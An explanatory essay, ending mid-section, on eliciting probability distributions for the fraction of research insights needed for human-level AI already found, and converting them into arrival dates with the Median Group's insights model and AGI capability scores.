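# Eliciting forecasts of how much of the research needed for human-level AI is complete

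## The question and how an answer to it is written down

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly every intellectual task people can do. To forecast when it will arrive, many surveyors ask experts for a year, or for the chance that it will exist by a given year. Another approach is to ask what share of the necessary ideas researchers have already found. Someone who answers "about half" and has a view on how fast new ideas turn up can then work out a date.

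Here, *insights* are advances in understanding that let AI systems do more with the same resources. The *fraction complete*, or X, is the share of the insights needed for human-level AI that has been found so far, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody can look X up, so forecasters can only have beliefs about it. *Elicitation* is the practice of questioning people in a planned way to turn their beliefs into probabilities.

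AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a basic method for forecasting a date, which is to divide a period of years by the fraction of the distance covered in that period to get the total time needed. If a field covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance would take 200 years, leaving 180. This assumes a steady pace. AI Impacts warns that if progress is speeding up, the true date will be sooner than the calculation suggests.

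The question is attractive partly because researchers have seen progress in their own field, but have not seen the future years they must consider when forecasting a date. It also provides a check on direct forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that experts' answers to the two questions seemed inconsistent, with their estimates of progress so far implying a much longer wait. The question is hard, though, and some forecasters prefer to start elsewhere. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson cites "what percentage of the way are we" as an example of a judgement-driven route to a forecast, then sets out to work out what one could reasonably believe before taking a stance on that question.

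The question can be traced to Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. He went back to an AI conference in 2012 and wondered how far the field had come since he left. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he compared the distance covered in twenty years with the distance still to go to human-level abilities, and gave his own guess for the areas he knew. He put the same question to other researchers over the next five years. Most of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) were 10% or less.

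Hanson's figure and X are easy to confuse, but they are different quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had 50% of the necessary insights in 1992 and 55% in 2012. Then X in 2012 is 0.55, while the answer to Hanson's question is 10%, because the field gained 5 of the 50 percentage points it still lacked in 1992. At the pace of those twenty years, the remaining 45 points would take another 180 years. At the average pace since 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research, they would take about 46 years. So a forecaster who has settled on a value of X still has to choose a pace, and that choice can matter as much as X does.

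The Median Group, a research group, based its forecasts directly on X, the fraction complete. It published an interactive model in 2018 and a new version in 2020. According to Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, the user must enter a probability distribution over X rather than a single percentage, and the model then converts that distribution into a curve of arrival dates by assuming that insights keep coming at a steady rate.

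### Probability as degree of belief

Assigning probabilities to X may seem odd because, if the question is well posed, X already has one value today, unlike the next roll of a die, and we just don't know what that value is.

The probabilities here measure that lack of knowledge. On the subjective view, a probability is a particular person's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this view through Augustus De Morgan, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti defined degrees of belief in terms of bets. If a ticket pays one dollar when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, your probability for the claim is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that researchers have found at most half of the insights considers 50 cents a fair price for the ticket "X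 is at most 0.5".

Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster prices the ticket "X is at most 0.2" at 60 cents and the ticket "X is at most 0.5" at 40 cents. A bettor can sell her the first ticket and buy the second from her, gaining 20 cents immediately. If X turns out to be 0.2 or less, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If X is above 0.2 but at most 0.5, only the bettor's ticket pays. If X is higher still, neither does. She loses at least 20 cents whatever X is. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call a person's probabilities *coherent* when nobody can make one against her. Probabilities that obey the ordinary rules of probability are always coherent.

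The betting definition is harder to apply when the claim is about X, because no bookmaker could settle the ticket until human-level AI exists and someone has counted the insights that went into it. The usual solution is to define the degree of belief as the price a person regards as fair, whether or not she ever places the bet. But with no money at stake, she has less reason to think hard about the answer. A person may also have no single fair price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone with imprecise opinions may buy at one price and sell only at a higher one. An AI researcher might plausibly pay up to 30 cents for the ticket on "at most half" and refuse to sell it for less than 60, in which case an exact percentage would misrepresent her opinion.

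Coherence is also a weak test. One forecaster can be 99% sure that researchers have found less than a hundredth of what they need, another can be 99% sure that they have found nearly all of it, and both can be perfectly coherent. A stronger test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days to which they give a 10% chance of rain. A forecaster can build up a record on other questions, but not on this one, because there is only one X.

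### Why "half done" is not enough

A listener can turn the bare answer "half" into a number of years by assuming a rate of progress. If AI research has run for seventy years, roughly the span since 1956, and insights arrive at a steady rate, the remaining half would take seventy more years. If researchers had only a fifth of the insights, the rest would take 280 years, and if they had four-fifths, it would take seventeen and a half. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

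A forecaster who finds all three values plausible, and who answers "half" because it is in the middle, leaves out most of her opinion. If the true figure is thirty points lower than her answer, the wait is 210 years longer than her answer implies, but if it is thirty points higher, the wait is only about 52 years shorter. Anyone who wants to derive dates from her forecast therefore needs to know how much probability she gives to the low values and how much to the high ones.

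The standard remedy is to ask for several points instead of one. A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), which was written for a medical setting, needs no changes.

 Its definition of an elicited quantile carries straight over to X:

$$P(X \le x_{\alpha}) = \alpha$$

Here α is the stated probability and x_α is the value the forecaster attaches to it. The *median* is the 50% quantile, the value she thinks X is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. A questioner can fix the value and ask for the probability ("what is the chance that at most 20% is done?") or fix the probability and ask for the value ("which fraction are you 90% sure that X exceeds?").

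Researchers in other fields routinely do this for quantities that, like X, must lie between 0 and 1. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each of several unknown probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority also starts with quantiles. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the first round of questions usually yields only a few, which partially describe the expert's beliefs, and analysts may then extend them to cover the values in between.

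### Forecaster A's curve

The extended statement is a *cumulative distribution*: a curve that gives, for each value x, the probability that the true quantity is at most x. For the fraction complete,

$$F(x) = P(X \le x).$$

The horizontal axis shows X, the fraction of the insights found, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The vertical axis shows the probability that X is at most that value. The curve can never fall from left to right, because whenever X is at most 0.2 it is also at most 0.5, so the probability at 0.5 can't be lower than the probability at 0.2.

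Take an invented forecaster, A. She gives a 10% chance that at most 20% of the insights are in hand, a 50% chance that at most 50% are, and a 90% chance that at most 80% are. Those answers put three points on the graph: (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.9). The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) complete the set, on the assumption that researchers have found something. Joining the five points with straight lines gives

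$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5x & 0 \le x \le 0.2 \\ 0.1 + \tfrac{4}{3}(x - 0.2) & 0.2 \le x \le 0.8 \\ 0.9 + 0.5(x - 0.8) & 0.8 \le x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The curve also gives probabilities that A never stated. At x = 0.3 its height is about 0.23, so she gives a 23% chance that at most 30% of the research is done. At x = 0.6 the height is about 0.63. The difference between the two heights, 40%, is her probability that X lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that more than a given share is done is 1 minus the height at that share. At x = 0.9 the height is 0.95, so she gives a 5% chance that more than 90% is done. The curve reaches 0.25 at about x = 0.31 and 0.75 at about x = 0.69, so she gives a 50% chance that X lies between about 0.31 and 0.69.

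Relying on the second digit of any of these figures would be a mistake. According to *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008), analysts often expect an expert's probabilities to be good only to the nearest 0.05, so A's "23%" is better read as "around a quarter".

The straight lines are also a choice, and not one A made. They treat equal stretches of x within each segment as equally likely, and their slope jumps from 0.5 to 1.33 at x = 0.2, which presumably reflects nothing she believes. Infinitely many curves pass through the same three points. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* gives the example of an expert who has stated a median and two quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles). It draws three curves that fit the expert's answers exactly but differ widely in the tails, beyond the outermost answers. Analysts therefore commonly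 fit a smooth curve from a standard family. According to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), they most often do this by minimizing the squared differences between the stated and fitted cumulative probabilities.

For A, the low tail matters most. Her answers put 10% probability below x = 0.2 but don't specify how that 10% is spread. The straight line puts one percentage point of it below x = 0.02, but she might put almost nothing there, or most of the 10%. On the steady-pace arithmetic above, X = 0.2 means a wait of 280 years and X = 0.02 means a wait of more than 3,400.

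### Other shapes of belief

Three more invented forecasters have the same median as A, 0.5, but their forecasts differ from hers in most other ways. The table shows the height of each one's curve at several values of x.

| Probability that X is at most: | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 90% | 100% |
| B (steep) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
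| C (flat) | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| D (two humps) | 45% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 55% | 100% |

B is sure that X lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so her cumulative curve stays at 0 until 0.4, climbs steeply to 1 by 0.6, and stays there. C has no idea and treats every value as equally likely, so her curve is a straight diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. The word "flat" can be confusing here because a flat belief like C's produces a steadily rising curve. A level stretch of a cumulative curve means that the forecaster gives no probability to the values in that range.

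D thinks that the field is either close to the end or barely under way. Her probability density has two humps with a trough between them, so her cumulative curve rises, stays nearly level for a long stretch, and then rises again. Her median is 0.5, yet she gives only a 10% chance to the entire range from 0.2 to 0.8, so an answer of "half done" would name a value she thinks unlikely. By the same arithmetic as before, she gives a 45% chance to a wait of 17.5 years or less and a 45% chance to a wait of 280 years or more. Whether beliefs shaped like D's are justified depends on the arguments about how many insights remain.

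A forecaster may think there is a real chance that researchers already have every insight they need and that only the building is left, which would take more computing power, more data and a great deal of engineering. That belief puts a lump of probability at X = 1. If the lump is 30%, the curve climbs to 0.7 as x approaches 1, then jumps to 1 at x = 1. The steady-pace calculation gives a wait of zero years for this case, so the forecaster has to estimate the building time separately and add it.

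A's curve, drawn with straight lines, has no such jump, so it gives zero probability to X being exactly 1, though nobody asked her about that. Her three answers would fit equally well with a curve that stays at 0.9 from x = 0.8 and jumps to 1 at x = 1, which would mean a 10% chance that the research is finished. The only way to find out which she means is to ask her separately how likely it is that the research is finished.

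People also commonly read these curves backwards. A steep rise near the left-hand edge means the forecaster believes little of the research is done, although it looks like good progress. A forecaster whose curve has reached 0.7 at x = 0.2, for example, gives a 70% chance that researchers have found a fifth of the insights or less. Her curve is above A's at that point because she thinks the field has made less progress.

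The confusion is understandable because forecasters also draw cumulative curves over calendar years, where an early rise means an early arrival. Among the forecasts of transformative or general AI that Epoch AI collected, Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates the computing power required by comparison with brains and evolution, gives an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Davidson's gives 6%, 11% and 20% for the same years. Cotra's curve is higher, so her forecast is sooner. When the horizontal axis shows the fraction complete, an early rise means a later arrival. At a steady pace, the forecaster who gives 70% to "a fifth or less" also gives a 70% chance to a wait of at least 280 years.

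## What counts as an insight and what the fraction is a fraction of

Two people who say AI research is "80% done" may mean different things. One may mean that researchers have 80% of the ideas they need, perhaps weighting big ideas more than small ones. The other may mean that today's systems can do 80% of what people can do, or that 80% of the work is done, measured in researchers' effort or in years.

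These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose human-level AI will turn out to need 20 insights, and researchers have found 16 of them in the seventy years since 1956. Each of the four missing insights is six times as important as each one found so far. Today's systems can do 60 out of 100 tasks that represent what people can do. Researchers have put in 200,000 person-years of work and will need another 800,000, which a much larger field will complete in twenty years.

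| What "complete" measures | So far | Total | Complete | Wait at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of insights | 16 | 20 | 80% | 17.5 years |
| Insights weighted by importance | 16 points | 40 points | 40% | 105 years |
| Capability | 60 tasks | 100 tasks | 60% | 47 years |
| Research effort | 200,000 person-years | 1,000,000 person-years | 20% | 280 years |
| Calendar time | 70 years | 90 years | 78% | 20 years |

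The last column applies the steady-pace arithmetic to each percentage. The true wait is twenty years, and only the share of calendar time reliably gives that answer. But nobody can know that share without already knowing the arrival date, so it's useless for forecasting. The plain count comes close only because of the numbers chosen here. A forecaster can use any of the other percentages, as long as she uses a pace in the same unit. If she thinks in person-years, for example, she has to allow for growth in the number of researchers.

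The fraction complete, X, is the plain count in the first row. Hanson's question about the distance to human-level abilities is closer to the measure in the capability row.

Forecasters could weight insights by importance instead of counting them equally, but importance is hard to define. Suppose two insights achieve nothing separately but together raise the number of tasks a system can do from 20 to 60. If an insight's importance is the gain when it arrives, whichever comes second gets credit for all 40 additional tasks. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages each insight's contribution over every possible order, so each would get 20 tasks here. Calculating it requires knowing how well a system would perform with every combination of insights, including insights nobody has found yet.

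In practice people rely on judgement. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances into three sizes: "business-as-usual" research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of pretrained transformers. This ranks advances but doesn't specify how many standard breakthroughs equal one paradigm shift. Suppose a field has had one paradigm shift and five standard breakthroughs, and needs one more paradigm shift. The field is 73% complete if a paradigm shift is worth three standard breakthroughs, and 54% complete if it is worth thirty.

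Even the unweighted X has a definite value only if people can count insights, human-level AI requires some fixed set of them, and extra computing power cannot substitute for a missing one. Each of these conditions is open to a serious objection.

### Can anyone count insights?

The transformer, the network design behind current language models, could count as one insight or several. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but translation researchers had used one of its main parts, attention, since 2014. Attention lets a network weigh every part of a text while processing each word. The transformer's residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers, came from image recognition in 2015. Its layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, dates from 2016. The main new step was to drop the word-by-word processing of earlier language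 networks and use attention instead. Khoja and Hiscott count all of this as a single paradigm shift, together with pretraining, which means first training a network on a large mass of general data.

Both ways of counting are defensible, but the size of the unit doesn't change X as long as the counter uses the same size throughout. In the invented case above, splitting each of the 20 insights into five smaller ones gives 80 found out of 100, which is still 80%.

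People can't easily do this for insights they haven't had. Past ideas come with papers, names and dates, so they're easy to divide finely. Missing ideas are usually listed as problems. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, includes hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller tasks) and continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends). Each problem might take one insight to solve or a dozen, and one insight might solve both. Someone who splits the 16 past insights into five each and leaves the four missing ones whole gets 80 out of 84, or 95%. This mistake raises X, and it's easy to make without noticing.

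The starting date raises a similar problem. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a short post proposing further lists of this kind, the Median Group's 2018 timeline of the insights behind current AI goes back to Han Dynasty China, roughly two thousand years ago. Chinese mathematicians of that period solved systems of linear equations by a method much like the one students learn today, and neural networks depend on linear algebra. The definition of X has no date limit, so any insight that human-level AI needs belongs in the count, no matter who found it or when.

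Counting old results changes both the fraction and the pace. Adding 20 pieces of early mathematics to the invented case gives researchers 36 of 40 insights, so X rises from 80% to 90%. If a forecaster then measures the pace over the whole two thousand years, the four missing insights take another 222 years, compared with 17.5 when she measured from 1956, even though the field hasn't changed. There is also no obvious place to stop adding old results, since AI research depends on writing, numerals and electricity too, and a list that included everything of that sort would put X close to 100% for almost any technology. One sensible fix is to choose a starting date and count only what came later. Another is to keep the long list but take the pace from recent decades. The Median Group uses its list to estimate how fast insights arrive, so the same choice affects the dates it forecasts.

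### What if there are several routes?

There may be several ways to build human-level AI, so "the insights needed for human-level AI" may not be a single list. Suppose one route needs insights a, b, c, d and e, another needs a, b, f and g, and researchers have a, b, c and d. They have 80% of the insights for the first route and 50% for the second. But if only insights that every route needs count as necessary, the list is just a and b, and X is 100% even though nobody can build the system yet.

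"Needed" is better read as "used on the route by which human-level AI first arrives", because it can't mean "needed on every route". X then has a single value, though that value depends on what researchers do in the future. A forecaster can express doubt about the route in her cumulative curve. If she gives 70% to the first route and 30% to the second, and is sure of the lists, her curve jumps by 0.3 at x = 0.5 and by 0.7 at x = 0.8.

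On this reading, a forecaster may have to lower her estimate of X after a good year of research. If the second route turns out to be the one that works, c and d no longer count, and the field was never more than half done. Something like this may already have happened. For decades many AI researchers wrote rules and facts into programs by hand, and someone assessing the field in 1985 would probably have counted their best ideas as progress towards human-level AI. It's debatable how many of those ideas belong on the list now.

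### Can computing power replace an insight?

An insight lets AI systems do more with the same resources. Training a larger version of a known network on more data doesn't count, however good the results, because it uses more resources. Discoveries about how to scale can count, though. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers were making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A smaller model trained on more text did better with the same amount of computation, so this finding counts as an insight. Engineering that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together is harder to classify. It mainly lets a company use more computing power at once, so most of it falls outside X, even if nobody can reach human-level AI without it.

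A more serious problem is that with enough computing power, researchers might not need some of the missing insights. Evolution produced human intelligence without any insights, through enormous trial and error. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also cites two 2024 studies that found a strong correlation between AI systems' abilities and the computing power used to train them. But systems trained with more computing power also tend to be newer and use better methods, so the correlation doesn't show that computing power can replace insights.

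The Median Group's answer is that computing power is expensive and finite, so spending it carefully won't be enough without new ideas. That may be right, but it concedes that the number of insights required depends on the budget. A more careful definition makes the dependence explicit. Let N(C) be the number of insights that a project with computing budget C would need, and let n(C) be how many of those researchers already have. Then

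$$X(C) = \frac{n(C)}{N(C)}$$

In the invented case, N is 20 and n is 16 at today's largest budget. If a budget a hundred times larger made two of the four missing insights unnecessary, X would be 16 out of 18, or 89%. Cheaper chips could raise the fraction complete without anyone having a new idea. A forecaster who wants X to measure ideas alone has to hold the budget fixed. She also has to forecast how budgets will grow, because the date depends on both ideas and budgets.

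### Why the total is out of sight

AI researchers don't know how many insights human-level AI requires, so they can't calculate what fraction they already have. The scientists who sequenced the human genome could report what share they had read because they knew roughly how many letters it contained. To count the missing insights, AI researchers would have to identify them, and someone who can identify an insight precisely already has most of it.

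Forecasters can list the problems they know about, but solving one problem often exposes another. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, he had reason to think he had 100% of the ideas it needed. Then a reviewer's questions exposed a gap, which took Wiles and Richard Taylor about a year to close. Mathematicians had a complete written argument to check, whereas the test of whether a set of AI insights is sufficient is to build the system and see whether it works.

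The number of needed insights found so far is uncertain too. Historians can list the ideas researchers have had, but which of them count toward it depends on the design that eventually succeeds. Even after human-level AI exists, someone would have to remove ideas from it one at a time to learn which ones it needed.

### Scores that fix the total by definition

One way round this is to define the finish line as a set of tests and measure what share of them a system passes. This is appealing when people disagree about whether AI has already reached the finish line. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave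 a definition, a test or a threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They break each ability into narrower ones and adapt tests of human ability to check for them. Each broad ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The framework is a set of task descriptions, so people grade a system themselves, using the best tests available at the time. It leaves out physical skills and doesn't try to measure economic value.

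| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

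In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still gave scores only for these two OpenAI models, though newer models had long since overtaken both. A single later score would also need careful handling, because scores can depend on the software used to run the test. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of on-the-spot reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a recent version, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the testers use for every model and 99.9% with software designed for OpenAI's models.

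The total also depends heavily on how one combines the ten abilities. An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of stricter averages instead:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s_i is the score on ability i. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the lowest scores lower the result more. At p = 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. These figures also depend on how zeros are handled. A zero on any ability would make every average with p at or below 0 equal to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

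Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything new lacks something essential. Yet his illustrative weights, which rely on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give reasoning 14%, memory storage 7% and speed 6%. Applied to the scores in the table, they raise GPT-5's total to about 64%, because its worst ability counts for less. Reynolds also criticises testing a system only once. He asks which figure belongs in the total if a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow.

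Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices and warn that the total "could be misleading". They note that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of abilities along with the total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that decades of validating tests on people don't show that the same tests measure the same property in machines. For example, a model with a long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, may seem to have lasting memory when it has none. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which builds on the ten-ability framework, lists as a limitation its assumption that human and machine abilities belong on one scale.

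Even if all of these problems were solved, the score would be a sound measure of capability (the third row of the first table) but not an estimate of X, because percentage points and insights don't come in fixed proportion. GPT-5 falls 43 points short of 100. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott go through the gaps one at a time and conclude that routine research and engineering will probably close almost all of them. The exception is long-term memory storage, which they expect to require one standard breakthrough. On their view, then, 33 of the missing points may need no major new idea, and the other 10 need one. They may be too optimistic about what current methods can do, but even if they are, points and insights still wouldn't come in fixed proportion.

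The score can also stay the same while research advances. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, both got zero for memory storage. They would have got the same score whether researchers had learned nothing about the problem in between or had come close to solving it. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the framework, concludes that nobody can forecast AGI with confidence, because an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extend. The total score does have a trend, but none of the 30 points gained between the two models came from memory storage. Gaining the remaining 43 points at the same rate would take until early 2029, but that trend gives no reason to expect the ten points for memory storage.

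Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. A forecaster who mistook GPT-5's 57% for X and put it into the steady-pace arithmetic would get a wait of about 53 years.

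## From the fraction to a date: the Median Group's insights model

For the 2018 version of its model, the Median Group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. It found that researchers had produced these insights at a roughly constant rate since 1945. The model extrapolates that rate to convert the user's beliefs about X into dates.

When the group introduced the 2020 version, it said it was trying to separate the effect of insights from that of growing computing power. The model's dates are therefore estimates of when the ideas will be in place, and they exclude the time needed to build the AI.

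The constant pace is strange because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously since 1945. The average researcher must be finding far fewer of these insights than before. Perhaps ideas are getting harder to find. That would fit what Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep up steady growth.

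The constant pace could also come from the way people make lists. Someone listing "major" insights may pick the handful that stand out in each decade, and so leave out more ideas from a busy decade. Such a list would look steady even if the field had sped up. *More Insight Timelines* suggests adding judgements of relative importance, which would help if recent insights were more important than old ones. But it's hard to judge the importance of an idea that is only a few years old.

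These explanations affect the forecast differently. If ideas are getting harder to find and a growing workforce has made up for it, the pace will drop once the workforce stops growing. If the pace has been rising but the list doesn't show it, the model's dates are too late.

### The conversion

Suppose researchers have found n insights and find r more each year. If those n are a fraction X of the total, then the total is n/X and the number still missing is n/X − n. Dividing by r gives the remaining time, T:

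$$T = \frac{n/X - n}{r} = \frac{n(1-X)}{rX} = \frac{n}{r}\left(\frac{1}{X} - 1\right)$$

The ratio n/r is the time researchers would need, at today's pace, to double the number of insights they have found. For example, with invented values of 200 insights found and 4 more found each year, n/r is 50 years. If X is 0.5, as many insights remain to be found as have been found, so the wait is 50 years. If X is 0.8, only a quarter as many remain, and the wait is 12.5 years. If X is 0.2, four times as many remain, and the wait is 200 years.

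A forecaster with a whole curve for X needs one more step. Researchers finish within t years if T is at most t, and rearranging the formula turns this into a condition on X:

$$T \le t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad X \ge \frac{n}{n + rt}$$

The right-hand side is the number of insights researchers have now, divided by the number they will have in t years. They will finish in time if today's stock is at least that share of the total. Since F(x) is the probability that X is at most x,

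$$P(T \le t) = 1 - F\!\left(\frac{n}{n + rt}\right)$$

For example, forecaster A gives researchers a 28% chance of finishing within 25 years. By then they would have 300 insights, and 200 divided by 300 is about 0.67. A's curve has a height of about 0.72 at 0.67, so she gives a 72% chance that X is lower than that and researchers miss the deadline.

The table does the same for all four invented forecasters, A, B (steep), C (flat) and D (two humps), using 200 insights found so far and a rate of 4 new insights a year.

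| Chance of having every insight within: | 12.5 years | 33 years | 50 years | 75 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 90% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| D | 45% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 55% |

All four have a median of 50 years because each has a median X of 0.5. But someone planning for the next decade or two would draw very different conclusions from them, because D gives a 45% chance of success within 12.5 years and B gives none.

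The conversion reverses the order of the quantiles. A's 90% quantile for X is 0.8, so she gives a 10% chance that X is higher. That becomes a 10% chance that the wait is shorter than 12.5 years, so 12.5 years is the 10% quantile of the wait. Her 10% quantile for X becomes the 90% quantile of the wait, 200 years.

The formula needs a small correction for a forecaster who puts a lump of probability, say 30%, at X = 1. At t = 0 it gives 1 − F(1), which is zero, but the right answer is 30%. Using the value of F just before it jumps at X = 1 corrects this.

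### Small differences at low fractions

At low values of X, one percentage point can move the date by decades. With the same invented numbers:

| Fraction complete | Wait | Wait if the fraction is one point higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 years | 783 years | 167 years |
| 10% | 450 years | 405 years | 45 years |
| 20% | 200 years | 188 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 50 years | 48 years | 2 years |
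| 80% | 12.5 years | 11.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 90% | 5.6 years | 4.9 years | 0.6 years |

The reason is that X is in the denominator. The wait changes by about (n/r)/X² years for each unit of X, so a small change at X = 0.05 moves the date a hundred times as far as the same change at X = 0.5. Few people can tell a field that is 5% complete from one that is 15% complete, and someone who says "about 10%" might accept either figure, but the wait is 950 years at 5% and 283 years at 15%.

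When the fraction is close to 100%, a small difference in years can be a large proportion of the remaining wait. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the wait from about a year to about six months. That could matter a great deal to somebody preparing for human-level AI, though at that point the time needed to build the system would probably matter more.

The long waits at the low end also make averages useless. A's straight-line curve gives some probability to every value of X down to zero, and the waits grow so fast as X approaches zero that her average wait is infinite, even though her median is 50 years. The infinite average comes entirely from the part of her curve below 0.2, whose shape she never specified, so anyone using this model should report medians and other quantiles instead.

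Randomness in when insights arrive adds much less uncertainty than A's doubts about X, which produce a range from 12.5 to 200 years. If insights arrive at random, averaging 4 a year, then 200 of them take 50 years, give or take about three and a half.

The user's percentage also has to refer to the same list of insights that the model uses. Suppose the model's list contains 250 insights found so far, including 50 pieces of old mathematics that the user doesn't count, and 200 are still missing. She would answer "half", because she counts 200 found and 200 missing. The formula would then calculate that 250 are missing and give 62.5 years instead of 50. A user who gives a percentage without reading the list could easily make this mistake.

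### When the pace changes

A constant pace is a middle case between a slowing field and an accelerating one. The field would slow down if researchers searched more or less at random. Suppose each missing insight has the same 2% chance of being found in any given year. Researchers would find about 4 a year when 200 are missing and 2 a year when 100 are missing, and the last one would take 50 years on average. Finding all 200 would take about 294 years on average, compared with 50 years at a constant 4 a year. Researchers don't search at random, but they tend to solve the easier problems first, which would have a similar effect.

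An accelerating field is easy to model if the pace grows by the same proportion each year. If it starts at r and grows continuously at a rate g, researchers find r(e^{gt} − 1)/g insights in t years. Setting that equal to the number missing, M, and solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{gM}{r}\right)$$

If 200 insights are missing and researchers find 4 a year at first, the wait is 25 years if that rate grows by 5% a year, compared with 50 years if it stays constant. To get probabilities, the forecaster replaces rt in the earlier formula with r(e^{gt} − 1)/g and reads her curve as before.

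| Yearly change in the pace | 80% complete (50 missing) | 50% complete (200 missing) | 20% complete (800 missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 2% | 14 years | never | never |
| None | 12.5 years | 50 years | 200 years |
| Grows 2% | 11 years | 35 years | 80 years |
| Grows 5% | 10 years | 25 years | 48 years |
| Grows 10% | 8 years | 18 years | 30 years |

The pace of research matters little to the forecast of someone who thinks the field is 80% complete, because the wait varies only between 8 and 14 years, but the forecast of someone who thinks it is 20% complete depends mostly on the pace. The gap between their forecasts shrinks from 187.5 years at a constant pace to 38 years at 5% growth. Growth also greatly reduces the effect of small differences between low fractions. The gap between the forecasts for 5% and 6% complete falls from 167 years to about 4.

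If the pace of discovery instead falls 2% a year, the number of further insights approaches 200 but never reaches it. Anyone who thinks X is 0.5 or lower would then have to conclude that human-level AI will never arrive by this route.

A forecaster could also take "half done" to mean that half of the necessary research effort has been spent. If the number of researchers has long grown 7% a year and continues to, cumulative effort doubles about every ten years, so the second half of the work would take about ten years. This gives much earlier dates than the insights model, but it assumes that a year of one person's research contributes as much now as it did in 1960. If the Median Group is right that insights have come at a constant rate while the workforce multiplied, a year of one person's research now produces fewer insights than it did then.

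### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A forecaster who uses one of the growing rows needs a reason to expect a break from the steady pace since 1945. The obvious reason is that AI systems now do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, examine whether this could cause what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more people or computing power.

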